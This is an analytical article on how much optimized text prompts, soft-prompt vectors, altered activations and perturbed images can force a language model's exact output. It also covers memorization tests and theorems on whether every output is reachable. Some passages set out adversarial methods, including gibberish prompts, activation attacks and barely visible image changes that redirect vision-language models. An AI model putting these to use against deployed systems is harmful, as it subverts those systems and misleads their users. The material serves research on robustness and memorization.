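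The advantage on LLaMA may be smaller than it looks. Chat models often begin with phrases like "Sure! Here's the sentence", as Llama-2-7B-chat did when Schwarzschild and colleagues asked it for a quote. The loss is calculated as if the target came first in the reply, so a model that opens this way gets a high loss even if it would then repeat the sentence perfectly. The gibberish prompt came from a search that minimized this same loss. The comparison also seems to cover mainly the gibberish prompts that worked.

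The plain request contains the whole target, but on average only about two of the gibberish's 20 tokens also occurred in the target, and prompts with more shared tokens did not succeed significantly more often. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "Wikipedia" or "wiki", although those words never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for news titles contained "news" or "title". The search may have found tokens that tell the model what kind of text to write, and then needed only a few more to specify the subject. This would help explain why short prompts can force a typical encyclopedia sentence but almost never a random string, for which there is no such shortcut.

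### How easily the prompts break

Most of these prompts stop working after a small change. When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced a single token at random, more than 70% of the successful prompts on the 7B models failed. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90%, and rearranging at least four broke over 95%. Removing the punctuation, which was common in the LLaMA2 prompts, broke 97%.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar experiment on prompts optimized to imitate the effect of ordinary ones. The experimenters replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown text and measured the change in the model's output distribution with KL divergence. The change was generally larger for the optimized prompts than for the ordinary prompts they imitated. The optimized prompts depended on nearly all their tokens, although the experimenters had expected only a few to matter.

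*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports milder results. The study first deleted every token that could be removed from a prompt without changing the continuation, which suggests that at least some optimized prompts contain filler. It then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. For 76.4% of these positions, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The last token of a prompt was the hardest to do without.

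These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. On average, about 303 of the 10,000 substitutes (3%) worked, so a token can have hundreds of acceptable replacements even though a random replacement nearly always breaks the prompt. The 3% applies to prompts without filler, so it is unsurprising that the complete 20-token prompts still worked somewhat more often after random changes.

Every working substitute also keeps the number of reachable outputs below the V^k limit, because two prompts that produce the same output add only one to the count. Ten-token prompts must therefore reach well under 50,000^10 texts, though nobody has measured how far under.

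An output is reachable even if the prompt that forces it is fragile, since one exact sequence of tokens is enough. But fragility makes it unlikely that a person would type such a prompt by chance.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild and colleagues test for memorization with the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it exactly under greedy decoding. For example, a 4-token prompt for the 12-token quotation "To be or not to be, that is the question." gives a ratio of 3, above their threshold of 1. Because the search may miss the shortest prompt, the measured ratio can be too low, but it can't be too high if the prompt really produces the text.

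Most of their tests used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, so they could check which texts the models had seen. With Pythia-1.4B, 100 famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47 of them were above 1. Larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion weights, compressed more of the quotations. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had a lower average ratio. Those above 1 were mostly strings that occur many times on the internet, such as a formulaic sentence about a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.

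The search never found a prompt shorter than the target when the targets were sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models' training. It also found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues take both results as signs that the measure doesn't mistake ordinary predictability for memorization.

The random strings add almost nothing to that case, because the counting limit nearly guarantees their result. With a vocabulary the size of Pythia's, there are about 50,000 times as many texts of L tokens as prompts shorter than L tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, for any model and any search. The chance of finding even one among 100 strings is at most 0.2%.

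A 20-token sentence at 3 bits per token carries 60 bits, and four prompt tokens carry slightly more than that. Ratios of up to about 5 are therefore possible in principle for ordinary English that the model has never seen, so the limit doesn't explain why none of the news sentences got above 1. That result reflects small Pythia models and this search, and might not hold for a model that predicts English better.

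A ratio above the threshold of 1 did not always mean that the model had stored the exact text. Schwarzschild and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations. The average ratio fell to 0.68, so the typical prompt was longer than the text. But 11% of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1, although their exact wording was presumably not in the training data. Perhaps some paraphrases stayed close to the original, or the model had learned the idea along with the words.

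The threshold for memorization can be changed. Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared the ratios with those of SMAZ, a program that compresses short texts and has memorized none of them. Far fewer texts count as memorized if the model's ratio has to be better than SMAZ's.

### Does a ratio above 1 show memorization?

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues produced a ratio above 1 for a text that Llama 2 13B could not have seen in training. The target was a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. They found a 22-token prompt for it, a ratio of 1.05. With the same procedure they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. But the Gretzky line is a famous quotation that long predates the model, so it does not count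 as unseen text.

To get these results, Cooper and colleagues changed the success condition. The code that Schwarzschild and colleagues released feeds in the prompt and the complete target together, instead of letting the model generate text, and checks whether each target token ranks first after the correct earlier tokens. In exact arithmetic this is equivalent to greedy decoding, but in practice the two calculations round numbers slightly differently. The search stops at the first prompt that passes, which often gives some token only a tiny lead, so a rounding difference can change that token and everything after it. In 11 of 16 runs, on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a prompt that the code marked as successful did not produce the target under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the published ratios contain this error, since they don't know what the original runs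 produced.

They replaced the ranking test with a requirement that the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities be at least 0.9. A 23-token target that meets this requirement has a probability of at least 0.9^23, or about 9%, so sampling would produce the whole text about once in 11 tries in the worst case.

The condition doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding produces the text. If 22 of the tokens were certain and the remaining one had a probability of 0.09, the prompt would pass, but the model would almost surely rank another token above that one. The Brunson prompt is therefore a counterexample to a modified version of the measure, and may not be one to the original. The new condition is also stricter in one way, because a text whose tokens each rank first with probability 0.4 would fail it despite passing the original test.

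The Brunson prompt also contains many of the target's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". The definition allows this. The 4-token prompt for "To be or not to be" also contains "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for reused tokens to the prompt's length, though they haven't tested this. If each of nine reused words counted as one extra token, the Brunson ratio would fall from 23/22 to 23/31, or 0.74. The Gretzky prompt reuses none of its target's words, so its ratio would stay the same.

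One ratio of 1.05 under a relaxed condition is weak evidence against using 1 as the threshold, but the counting argument gives a better reason to distrust that threshold. At 3 bits per token, an ordinary 23-token sentence carries about 70 bits, which five prompt tokens can hold. So a prompt one token shorter than its target can work even if the model hasn't stored the sentence, as long as it predicts English fairly well. As models get better at predicting text, more unseen sentences should pass a fixed threshold. A ratio of 3 or 4 is stronger evidence that the model stored the text, especially when the prompt doesn't contain the target's words, but how much stronger depends on the ratios the same search achieves on unseen text.

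Cooper and colleagues propose to measure that. They collect texts that resemble the suspected ones but can't have been in the model's training data, and run the same procedure on both. A suspected text counts as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all the unseen texts. For example, with 5,000 unseen texts and an accepted error rate of 0.1%, its score has to be higher than the fifth-highest among them.

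Comparing training text with unseen text matters even without optimized prompts. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, reproduced the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data 7.5% of the time. For passages written later, the rate was 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. When told to repeat a 50-token text word for word, the instruction-tuned version succeeded on 70.1% of the training texts and 70.6% of the unseen ones, so its success at this task is no evidence of memorization.

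They have not done the same for the compression ratio, which they tested on only a few quotations. Someone would have to run the search on many unseen sentences with a newer model to learn how high the ratio gets without memorization.

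## How much more can soft prompts and altered activations force?

Ten-token text prompts can reach few outputs because they carry only about 156 bits. Each vector in a soft prompt is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it can carry far more. In one experiment, a single vector made a language model write out more than a thousand tokens of a book.

### How many tokens can one vector fix?

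The counting argument for text prompts also works for vectors, because a computer stores each number with limited precision. A vector of d numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(d·b) possible values. One vector can therefore reach all V^L texts of L tokens only if

L ≤ d·b / log2(V)

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) calculates the maximum length at which a single input vector could encode any possible text. Llama-3.2-1B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each, so one vector holds 32,768 bits. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, which makes 16.97 bits per token, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens. The vectors of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, which doubles the limit to 3,862.

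This limit applies to arbitrary strings of tokens. If ordinary English carries 3 bits per token, 32,768 bits are enough to specify any plausible passage of up to about 10,900 tokens. But the formula counts only the bits that go in. Whether the model can turn them into text depends on its weights, and it was not trained on vectors that stand for whole passages.

Vectors are also much easier to optimize than tokens, because they can change gradually. The program computes the gradient, moves the vector slightly in the direction that makes the target more likely, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

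### Fort's scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how the length of the forced output grows with the number of vectors the search controls. Each run starts with a context of random tokens and a target of *t* random tokens. The model's first layer turns the context into vectors, and the search adds freely chosen numbers to the first *a* vectors. After 300 steps, the program calculates the fraction of target tokens that the model ranks first when given the context and the correct earlier target tokens.

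The changes come right after the first layer and can be any size, so each altered vector can take any value. Fort calls these vectors activations, but they are the same thing as soft prompts. Fort made only exploratory runs with changes at deeper layers, so it is still unclear whether altering activations halfway through a model gives as much control.

For short targets nearly every token comes out right, and for long ones nearly none do. Fort fits a smooth curve to the results and reads off t_max, the length at which half the target tokens are correct. It follows a simple law:

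t_max = κ·f·a/n

Here a is the number of altered vectors and f is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the search may change. The same alteration may have to work for several contexts, each with its own target, and n is the number of contexts. The constant κ is the number of output tokens per altered vector, which differs between models. If κ is 128 and the search may change half of the numbers in each of four vectors to serve two contexts, t_max is 128 × ½ × 4 / 2 = 128 tokens.

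The reasoning behind the law is that the bits a search controls on the input must be in proportion to the bits it fixes on the output. Two contexts need twice as many output bits, so each target can be only half as long. The measurements for Pythia-1.4B, with every number open to change, show how well this works:

| Altered vectors (a) | Contexts at once (n) | Measured t_max | Law with κ = 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
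| 1 | 8 | 17 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 124 | 119 |
| 2 | 1 | 262 | 238 |
| 4 | 1 | 511 | 476 |
| 8 | 1 | 910 | 952 |

The fit is good over a 60-fold range but worse for some other models. On Phi-1, a Microsoft model, t_max rose more than sixfold, from 32 tokens with one altered vector to 205 with four.

Fort then compares models by the number of input bits needed for each output bit, which is d·b/(κ·log2 V):

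| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

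The value of κ for Pythia-1.4B is slightly higher here because it includes runs in which only some of the numbers could change. Fort considers the last column remarkably stable, at roughly 15 to 25 for the Pythia models, although their sizes differ by a factor of 40. That supports the idea that the size of the vector matters more than the number of weights. But vector size clearly isn't the only factor, since Phi-1 needs three times as many input bits as Pythia-410M, and Pythia-2.8B has a lower κ than Pythia-1.4B despite its larger vectors.

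At a t_max of 124, half of the 124 chosen tokens are still wrong. In real generation, the first wrong token would go back into the context and probably cause more errors, so a single vector can control the text exactly only over a shorter length. In Fort's one example of exact text, changing all 1,024 numbers of the first token's vector made a model continue "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" with 40 tokens of poetry. Changing only 25 of the numbers was enough to make it answer "turtle".

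### Distance between the vector and the output

In the main experiments, the target comes right after the altered vectors. In a test on Pythia-70M, Fort put up to 2,000 random tokens between them. With up to about 100 tokens in between, one vector controlled about 24 output tokens. Beyond that, each doubling of the distance reduced the number it controlled by about four. At 2,000 tokens, close to the longest text this model can handle, one vector still controlled about 8.

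In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments with text prompts, by contrast, failures already became more common as the fixed text grew from 8 to 32 tokens. The results aren't quite comparable, because their fixed text came from Wikipedia and Fort's was random. Wikipedia text strongly affects which continuations are likely, and the prompt has to overcome that, while random tokens have very little effect. One vector might lose control of the output faster with 2,000 tokens of real instructions than with random tokens.

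### Comparing tokens and vectors on one model

Fort also searched over text prompts on Pythia-70M, which allows a direct comparison. The search began with a context of 40 random tokens and replaced them one at a time from the front, choosing each replacement as greedy back-generation does. Forcing one random target token took about 12 replaced tokens, forcing two took 17 and forcing four took 33. These are again the points at which a fitted curve crosses 50%.

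The first of these figures agrees with the result for Falcon-7b, where prompts of up to ten tokens forced 46% of random next tokens. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since Falcon-7b is a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M and Bhargava and colleagues used a better search for their longer prompts.

On this model, one altered vector controls about 24 output tokens, while one prompt token controls about a tenth of an output token. Before comparing these results with what the bit counts predict, two errors in the paper need correcting. Fort gives the number of possible values of a vector of 512 16-bit numbers as 2^2048, but it is 2^8192, since 512 × 16 = 8,192. The table of models uses the correct product. The conclusion also inverts the predicted ratio between vectors and tokens.

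A third problem is how Fort averages the results of the three searches, which give 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120 output tokens per prompt token. Fort reports an average of 0.12, or about 8 prompt tokens per output token. The lowest estimate is the most precise, and the average comes to 0.12 only if the least precise estimates get the most weight. The usual method, which gives more weight to more precise estimates, yields 0.093, or about 11 prompt tokens per output token.

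On this model, a vector holds 8,192 bits and a token 15.6, so a vector would force about 525 times as much output if it used each bit equally well. The measured factor is about 200 with Fort's average and 260 with the corrected one. It is lower because forcing one output bit takes about 22 input bits with vectors and 8 to 11 with tokens. Fort's explanation is that training taught the model to respond to tokens, and most vectors are unlike anything it has seen.

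### A book passage in a single vector

To test how much text one vector can hold, Kuratov and colleagues put a single trainable vector in front of a passage, froze the model's weights, and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make every token of the passage as likely as possible. Each passage gets its own vector, which takes from about a dozen seconds to 20 minutes to find on a high-end graphics processor.

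They used 50 passages of each length from books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They also used fan fiction published after October 2024 and sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, because the models may have seen the books in training. The table shows the longest passages for which the model ranked more than 99% of the tokens first, given the correct earlier tokens.

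| Model | Numbers per vector | Book passage, tokens | Random words, tokens | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 72 | 431 | 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 141 | 740 | 1,026 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
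| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. The maximum for fan fiction was the same as for books, so the model didn't need to have memorized the passage. The threshold for success was 99% of tokens correct, which allows up to 15 wrong tokens in a 1,568-token passage. Any of those errors could make the model diverge from the passage when it generates the text itself.

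In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) trained one vector for each of 60 passages from an English blog post on machine learning and a Spanish university website. Each vector had to make the model reproduce its passage exactly. With Llama 3.1 8B, all 60 did, including those for passages averaging more than 200 tokens. At the reported speeds, training took about two minutes for each of the longer blog passages. By comparison, a failed search for a text prompt that forces Falcon-7b to output a single target token took 11 to 20 minutes.

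A vector that produces 1,568 tokens takes up more storage than the text itself. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the text, stored as ordinary characters, needs only 0.8 times as many bits as the vector, and the standard compression program zlib more than halves the size of such texts. The adversarial compression ratio would therefore be meaningless for soft prompts, because it counts the positions in a prompt and not the bits they take up.

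### Surprisal sets the limit

The number of tokens a vector can hold depends on the text, but for the Llama models the number of bits varies little. Kuratov and colleagues calculate the information gained by subtracting a passage's total surprisal with the vector from its total surprisal without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain averages 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words.

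A vector can usually reproduce a passage with a surprisal below about 4,866 bits. If the passage has more, the vector removes about that many bits, so a 6,000-bit passage would still have a surprisal of about 1,100 bits with the best vector the search finds. A vector can reproduce fewer tokens of random words than of English because each token has more surprisal. Spread over 1,568 tokens, 4,866 bits come to 3.1 per token, close to the 3 bits per token that the estimates for text prompts assumed for English.

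Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary should be harder to force than random words, because words often split into several tokens and the later ones are easy to guess from the first. Random tokens carry at least 17 bits each, so the rule predicts that one vector for Llama-3.1-8B can force at most about 270 of them.

Only some of the models Kuratov and colleagues tested support their conclusion that the capacity of a vector doesn't depend on the kind of text. On the Pythia models, a vector gained 26% to 46% more bits on random words than on books. The gain was also larger on random words for OPT-1.3B, another older model, and for all four sizes of Mamba, which isn't a transformer. A budget in bits is therefore only a rough guide for these models.

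More vectors hold more text, almost in proportion. Sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens on Llama-3.2-1B, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for a single vector. On Pythia-160M, 32 vectors held 2,016 tokens, nearly the longest text the model accepts. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors could hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't test this. The trend is consistent with a theorem in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) that the information a transformer takes from a prompt can grow at most linearly with the prompt's length.

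### Producing the whole text at once

In all these experiments the model also sees the earlier tokens of the passage, which help it guess the next one. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed those tokens. They filled the entire input with trained vectors and read off all the output tokens in a single run of the model, one per position.

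One vector copied to every position failed even for two-token texts. Using one vector in the first position and another in all the rest worked, and Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text or 512 tokens of random words, again at 99% accuracy. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that token-by-token decoding usually stored about twice as much information for natural text, and up to five times as much. For random words, where earlier tokens do little to help predict later ones, the two methods often stored similar amounts.

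This fits the idea that the vector supplies what the model can't predict. But the surprisal budget no longer explains the results well. Texts the model had generated were more predictable than random words, yet the vectors stored fewer bits of them. Without the earlier tokens as input, the model can't fully use its ability to predict language.

### Why is so much of the capacity unused?

Llama-3.1-8B's vector can hold 65,536 bits, and the experiments recovered about 4,500 to 4,900 bits of text from it, or about 7%. For the Pythia models, the share is between 2% and 5%.

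Fort's results look better than this, with one output bit for about 16 input bits on Pythia-1.4B, or 6%. But the calculation counts all the tokens up to t_max, and half of these are wrong. Counting only the correct ones roughly halves the figures and brings them closer to what Kuratov and colleagues found for random words:

| Model | Bits fixed per vector, all tokens up to t_max (Fort) | Correct tokens only | Bits gained, random words (Kuratov and colleagues) |
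|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 565 | 283 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,095 | 547 | 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,005 | 1,003 | 1,108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,638 | 819 | 1,026 |

The remaining difference is in the expected direction, because Fort's search stopped after 300 steps and the other ran for up to 5,000. Pythia-2.8B also did worse than Pythia-1.4B in both experiments.

Capacity per number varies less across the Llama models than Kuratov and colleagues thought. They list the vectors of Llama-3.2-3B as having 4,096 numbers, the same as the 8B model, and conclude that the larger model uses the same space better. Sastre and Rosá give the correct figure, 3,072. With it, each vector added 1.11, 1.10 and 1.11 bits of random words per number on the 1B, 3B and 8B models. The close agreement must be partly luck, since results for individual texts vary by around 20%. Still, capacity seems to grow in proportion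 to the size of the vector, at about one bit per number instead of 16.

The gap may exist partly because most of the 16 bits have little effect on the model's output. The last few bits change a number only slightly, and such small changes rarely affect which token ranks first. We'd expect a budget of 1.1 bits per number if the model could reliably distinguish only about two values of each. Fort also suspects that the models don't use the full 16 bits. Similarly, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that trained weights store about 3.5 to 3.6 bits each, and training at higher precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

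Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tested on Llama-3.2-1B how sensitive the two-vector method is to noise. They added noise of 5% to 100% of the first vector's length, and the output became less accurate as the noise grew. If a vector must still produce its text after noise is added, it has to be far from the vectors for other texts, which leaves room for fewer texts.

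Many vectors also produce the same text, and all but one of them add nothing to the number of texts that can be reached. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same passage from different random starting points, and these were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that in their one-run method, slightly curved paths connect the solutions for one text, and every point along such a path works almost equally well. If a vector on Llama-3.1-8B can reach about 2^4,866 texts, there are on average 2^60,670 vectors for each. The same explanation applies here, because a model whose output doesn't change with small differences between vectors must map many vectors to one text.

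As with text prompts, the measured capacities are lower bounds, because the searches may have missed vectors that would have worked. Sastre and Rosá tried to make Llama 3.2 1B reproduce 20 blog passages of about 213 tokens. The model reproduced only one exactly, and on average it got 60% of the tokens right. They attributed the failures to the model's small size, but a different search by Kuratov and colleagues evidently did much better, reaching 512 tokens with a model of the same size. Sastre and Rosá used a step size up to 100 times larger and stopped after 3,000 steps instead of 5,000.

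I expect a better search to raise the figures somewhat, but not by the factor of 14 that Llama-3.1-8B would need to reach the ceiling. Three Llama models of different sizes gave nearly the same bits per number, which probably would not happen if the search were missing most solutions. The model's training also matters. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, but a vector gained twice as many bits on the Llama model.

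### Images as a continuous input

Ordinary users can't feed vectors into a commercial model, but Fort points out two indirect routes. Some systems add retrieved documents to the input as vectors, and models that accept images convert each picture into vectors placed among the text vectors. A search can therefore change an image's pixels to influence the vectors the language model receives.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which can take 256 values. If a search may change each number by at most 4 steps up or down, a change that is hard to see, it has 9 choices per number, or 3.2 bits. That makes about 477,000 bits, enough to specify some 28,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary. The real limit is certainly much lower, because the network that converts the image into vectors passes on only part of this information, and the language model does not use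 most of what the vectors can hold.

Finding the right pixels can be hard as well. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) describes trying to make LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, produce an exact chosen output. The standard method, which repeatedly shifts every pixel value a small step in the direction of the gradient, failed on randomly chosen images and questions. Forcing a sentence involves a new set of probabilities for each token, each dependent on the tokens before it, while making a classifier assign the wrong label involves only one set. The study therefore proposes searching over unrestricted numbers that a formula converts into an image within the allowed range.

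*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) tests two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, by changing an image until the vectors computed from it resemble those of another picture, such as one of a dog. Each pixel value changes by at most 4 steps out of 255, and the program rounds the result to whole steps so that it survives being saved as an ordinary image file. A label such as "dog" takes only a token or a few, so this kind of experiment tests how small a change can be and still work, not how long a text an image can force.

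## Do theorems show that every output can be produced by some input?

Experiments alone can't settle whether every output can be produced by some input, because a failed search doesn't show that an output is out of reach. Two theorems address the question, but neither determines which texts a typed prompt can produce. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that GPT-style models are surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved what looks like the opposite. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of inputs and outputs.

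### Why a layer can produce any vector

Jiang and Haghtalab treat the model as a function from vectors to vectors. The input is one freely chosen vector per position, as in a soft prompt, and the output is the final activation at each position. In most current models each layer has two blocks. One performs attention, and the other is a small neural network that works on each position separately. Both have the same form:

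g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Here f is the block's computation. The "+ x" is a residual connection, which adds the block's input to the output of f. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's components and rescales the result to a standard length. For example, the vector (5, 1) has an average of 3, so subtracting it gives (2, −2), and rescaling gives (1, −1). The vector (50, 10) also gives (1, −1). Real models then apply a learned scale and offset. Normalizing before f, as here, is called pre-layer normalization.

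However long x is, LN(x) has a limited length. If f is continuous, f(LN(x)) therefore has a limited length too, say at most M. To produce a vector y, we need an x for which x + f(LN(x)) = y, or

x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side is a continuous function of x that always stays within M of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a function maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the x we need.

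The argument is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose g(x) = x + h(x), where h is continuous and always between −3 and 3, and we want g(x) = 100. At x = 96, g is at most 99, and at x = 104, it is at least 101. Since g is continuous, it must equal 100 somewhere in between. Brouwer's theorem gives the same result for vectors with thousands of components.

The proof also works for a whole sequence of vectors at once, so f may mix positions, as attention does. If every block can produce every vector, so can a stack of blocks, because some input to the last block produces the target, some input to the block before it produces that input, and so on back to the first block.

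Jiang and Haghtalab state the result for almost all weights, but their proof covers every choice of weights. If all the weights in f are zero, then g(x) = x, which produces every vector. So the theorem applies equally to a trained model, an untrained one, and one that returns its input unchanged.

The proof also shows roughly where to find the input. Residual connections carry a vector through the model, and each block moves it by a limited distance, so the whole model moves it by at most some constant C. An input that produces a particular output vector therefore lies within C of that output. This resembles the "trivial solution" that Bhargava and colleagues excluded from their definition of reachability, in which the controller writes the output itself.

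### Where the normalization is undefined

Layer normalization is undefined when all components are equal. For example, subtracting the average from (4, 4) leaves (0, 0), and rescaling then divides by zero. Jiang and Haghtalab note that real implementations avoid this by adding a small number ε to the denominator. They leave ε out of their formulas for simplicity and state that this doesn't change the proofs.

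The proof needs ε because Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function. Without ε, the theorem being proved is false. A counterexample uses vectors with two components and an f that returns its input unchanged. LN(x) is then (1, −1) if the first component is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is. Adding it to x increases the difference between the two components by 2, so they differ by more than 2 in every output, and no input produces (1, 0).

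With ε, LN(x) changes smoothly from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) as the first component of x rises past the second, which closes the gap. With ε = 0.00001 added under the square root as usual, the input (0.5018, 0.4982) gives approximately (1, 0). Real models include ε, so the theorem holds for them.

### Attention alone can't produce every output

Without normalization and a residual connection, the guarantee disappears. Jiang and Haghtalab show this for plain attention and for plain two-layer networks.

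Consider attention on two positions, with single numbers a1 and a2 in place of vectors. For a certain choice of weights, the first output is a1. The second is an average of a1 and a2, weighted by exp(−a1·a2) and exp(−a2²). If the first output has to be 0, then a1 = 0 and the second output is

a2 / (exp(a2²) + 1)

This never exceeds 0.28, because the weight on a2 shrinks much faster than a2 grows. No input produces the outputs 0 and 1.

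A two-layer network multiplies its input by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds an offset. If every entry in the second matrix's first row is positive, the first component of the output can't fall below the first component of the offset.

These examples show that the set of weights for which such layers aren't surjective has nonzero measure, but such weights may still be very rare. The smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 intermediate values in each of these networks. If each weight were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a given row was entirely positive would be 1 in 2^3072.

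Softmax prevents attention from being surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that, for almost all weights, retention, a form of attention without softmax, can produce every output except a negligible set. When the input is a single number a, the output has the form m·a + n·a³, which takes every value from minus infinity to plus infinity.

### What happens when the model writes its own input

The theorem concerns a single run of the model, in which we can freely choose an input vector for each output vector. In ordinary generation, someone chooses only the prompt, and the model's own output then becomes its input.

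In an appendix, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails for every choice of weights and every prompt length in the following setup. The model reads a soft prompt and outputs a vector b1, then takes b1 as its next input and outputs b2. The model moves an input vector by at most C, so b2 must lie within C of b1. For example, if C is 50 and b1 is the zero vector, no prompt can produce a b2 of length 60.

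This rules out some pairs of vectors, but it doesn't rule out any pair of tokens. A text model picks a token and feeds back that token's vector instead of b1, so the next final activation lies within C of the token's vector. Every next token may still be possible, because C is a worst-case sum over all the blocks and could be very large.

So the paper's claim that GPT-style models have an input for every output is correct only for a single run. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't apply directly to prompts that rely on generation. Surjectivity holds again if the model receives a new, freely chosen vector before each output. They prove this for a type of robot controller that reads a new observation before each action.

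The same argument limits the theorem when a fixed starting text follows the prompt. The last position before the output then holds a fixed token, and the prompt can influence that position only through attention. The theorem guarantees the first output token only if the last input vector is free, so it doesn't guarantee even that token in this case.

### Sentences that GPT-2 had never seen

To test the theorem, Jiang and Haghtalab searched for inputs that would make GPT-2 produce 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. They optimized one input vector at a time, taking 200 gradient steps for each and keeping the earlier vectors fixed. The search succeeded for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token.

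GPT-2 is much older than the articles, so it can't have memorized them. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that an output alone is weak evidence that a model stored a text, especially if the input is unusual. The warning is fair for inputs like these, which supply a free vector for every output token, but it applies much less to a short text prompt that produces a long passage.

Getting from a final activation to a particular token takes another step. The model scores each token i by the dot product of the final activation b and a fixed vector h_i. If h_i has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, token i gets the highest score whenever b points in the direction of h_i, and making b longer brings the token's probability close to 1. Jiang and Haghtalab claim this only for tokens that meet that condition. Many real models, including GPT-2 and Llama, normalize the final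 activation again before scoring. This limits the length of b, so the probability can't come arbitrarily close to 1, and whether a token can rank first at all depends on the output layer.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover text prompts

The fixed-point argument works only if the input can be any point in a continuous space. In a text prompt, each input vector must be one of the V token vectors. The vector x that solves the equation will almost never be one of these, and replacing it with the nearest token vector can change the output completely.

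The counting limit also rules out a version of the theorem for short text prompts. The theorem about vectors isn't needed for long prompts, because the copying prompt makes most outputs reachable.

Even where the theorem applies, it gives no method for finding the input, because the proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists without locating it. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the search could be infeasible in the worst case. For vectors, gradients make the search quick in practice, as the GPT-2 test shows. For text prompts, a related problem is NP-complete. The searcher must also know the whole output beforehand, so this kind of control doesn't extract new information from a model.

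### Prompts almost never match a steered activation exactly

Activation steering adds a vector λv to the model's activations at some layer. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no text prompt produces the same activations without steering.

The argument is that there are too few prompts to produce every activation. All possible prompts can be listed one after another, and each gives a single activation at a given layer and position. These activations are individual points in a continuous space, so a prompt can produce a shifted activation only if it lands exactly on one of them.

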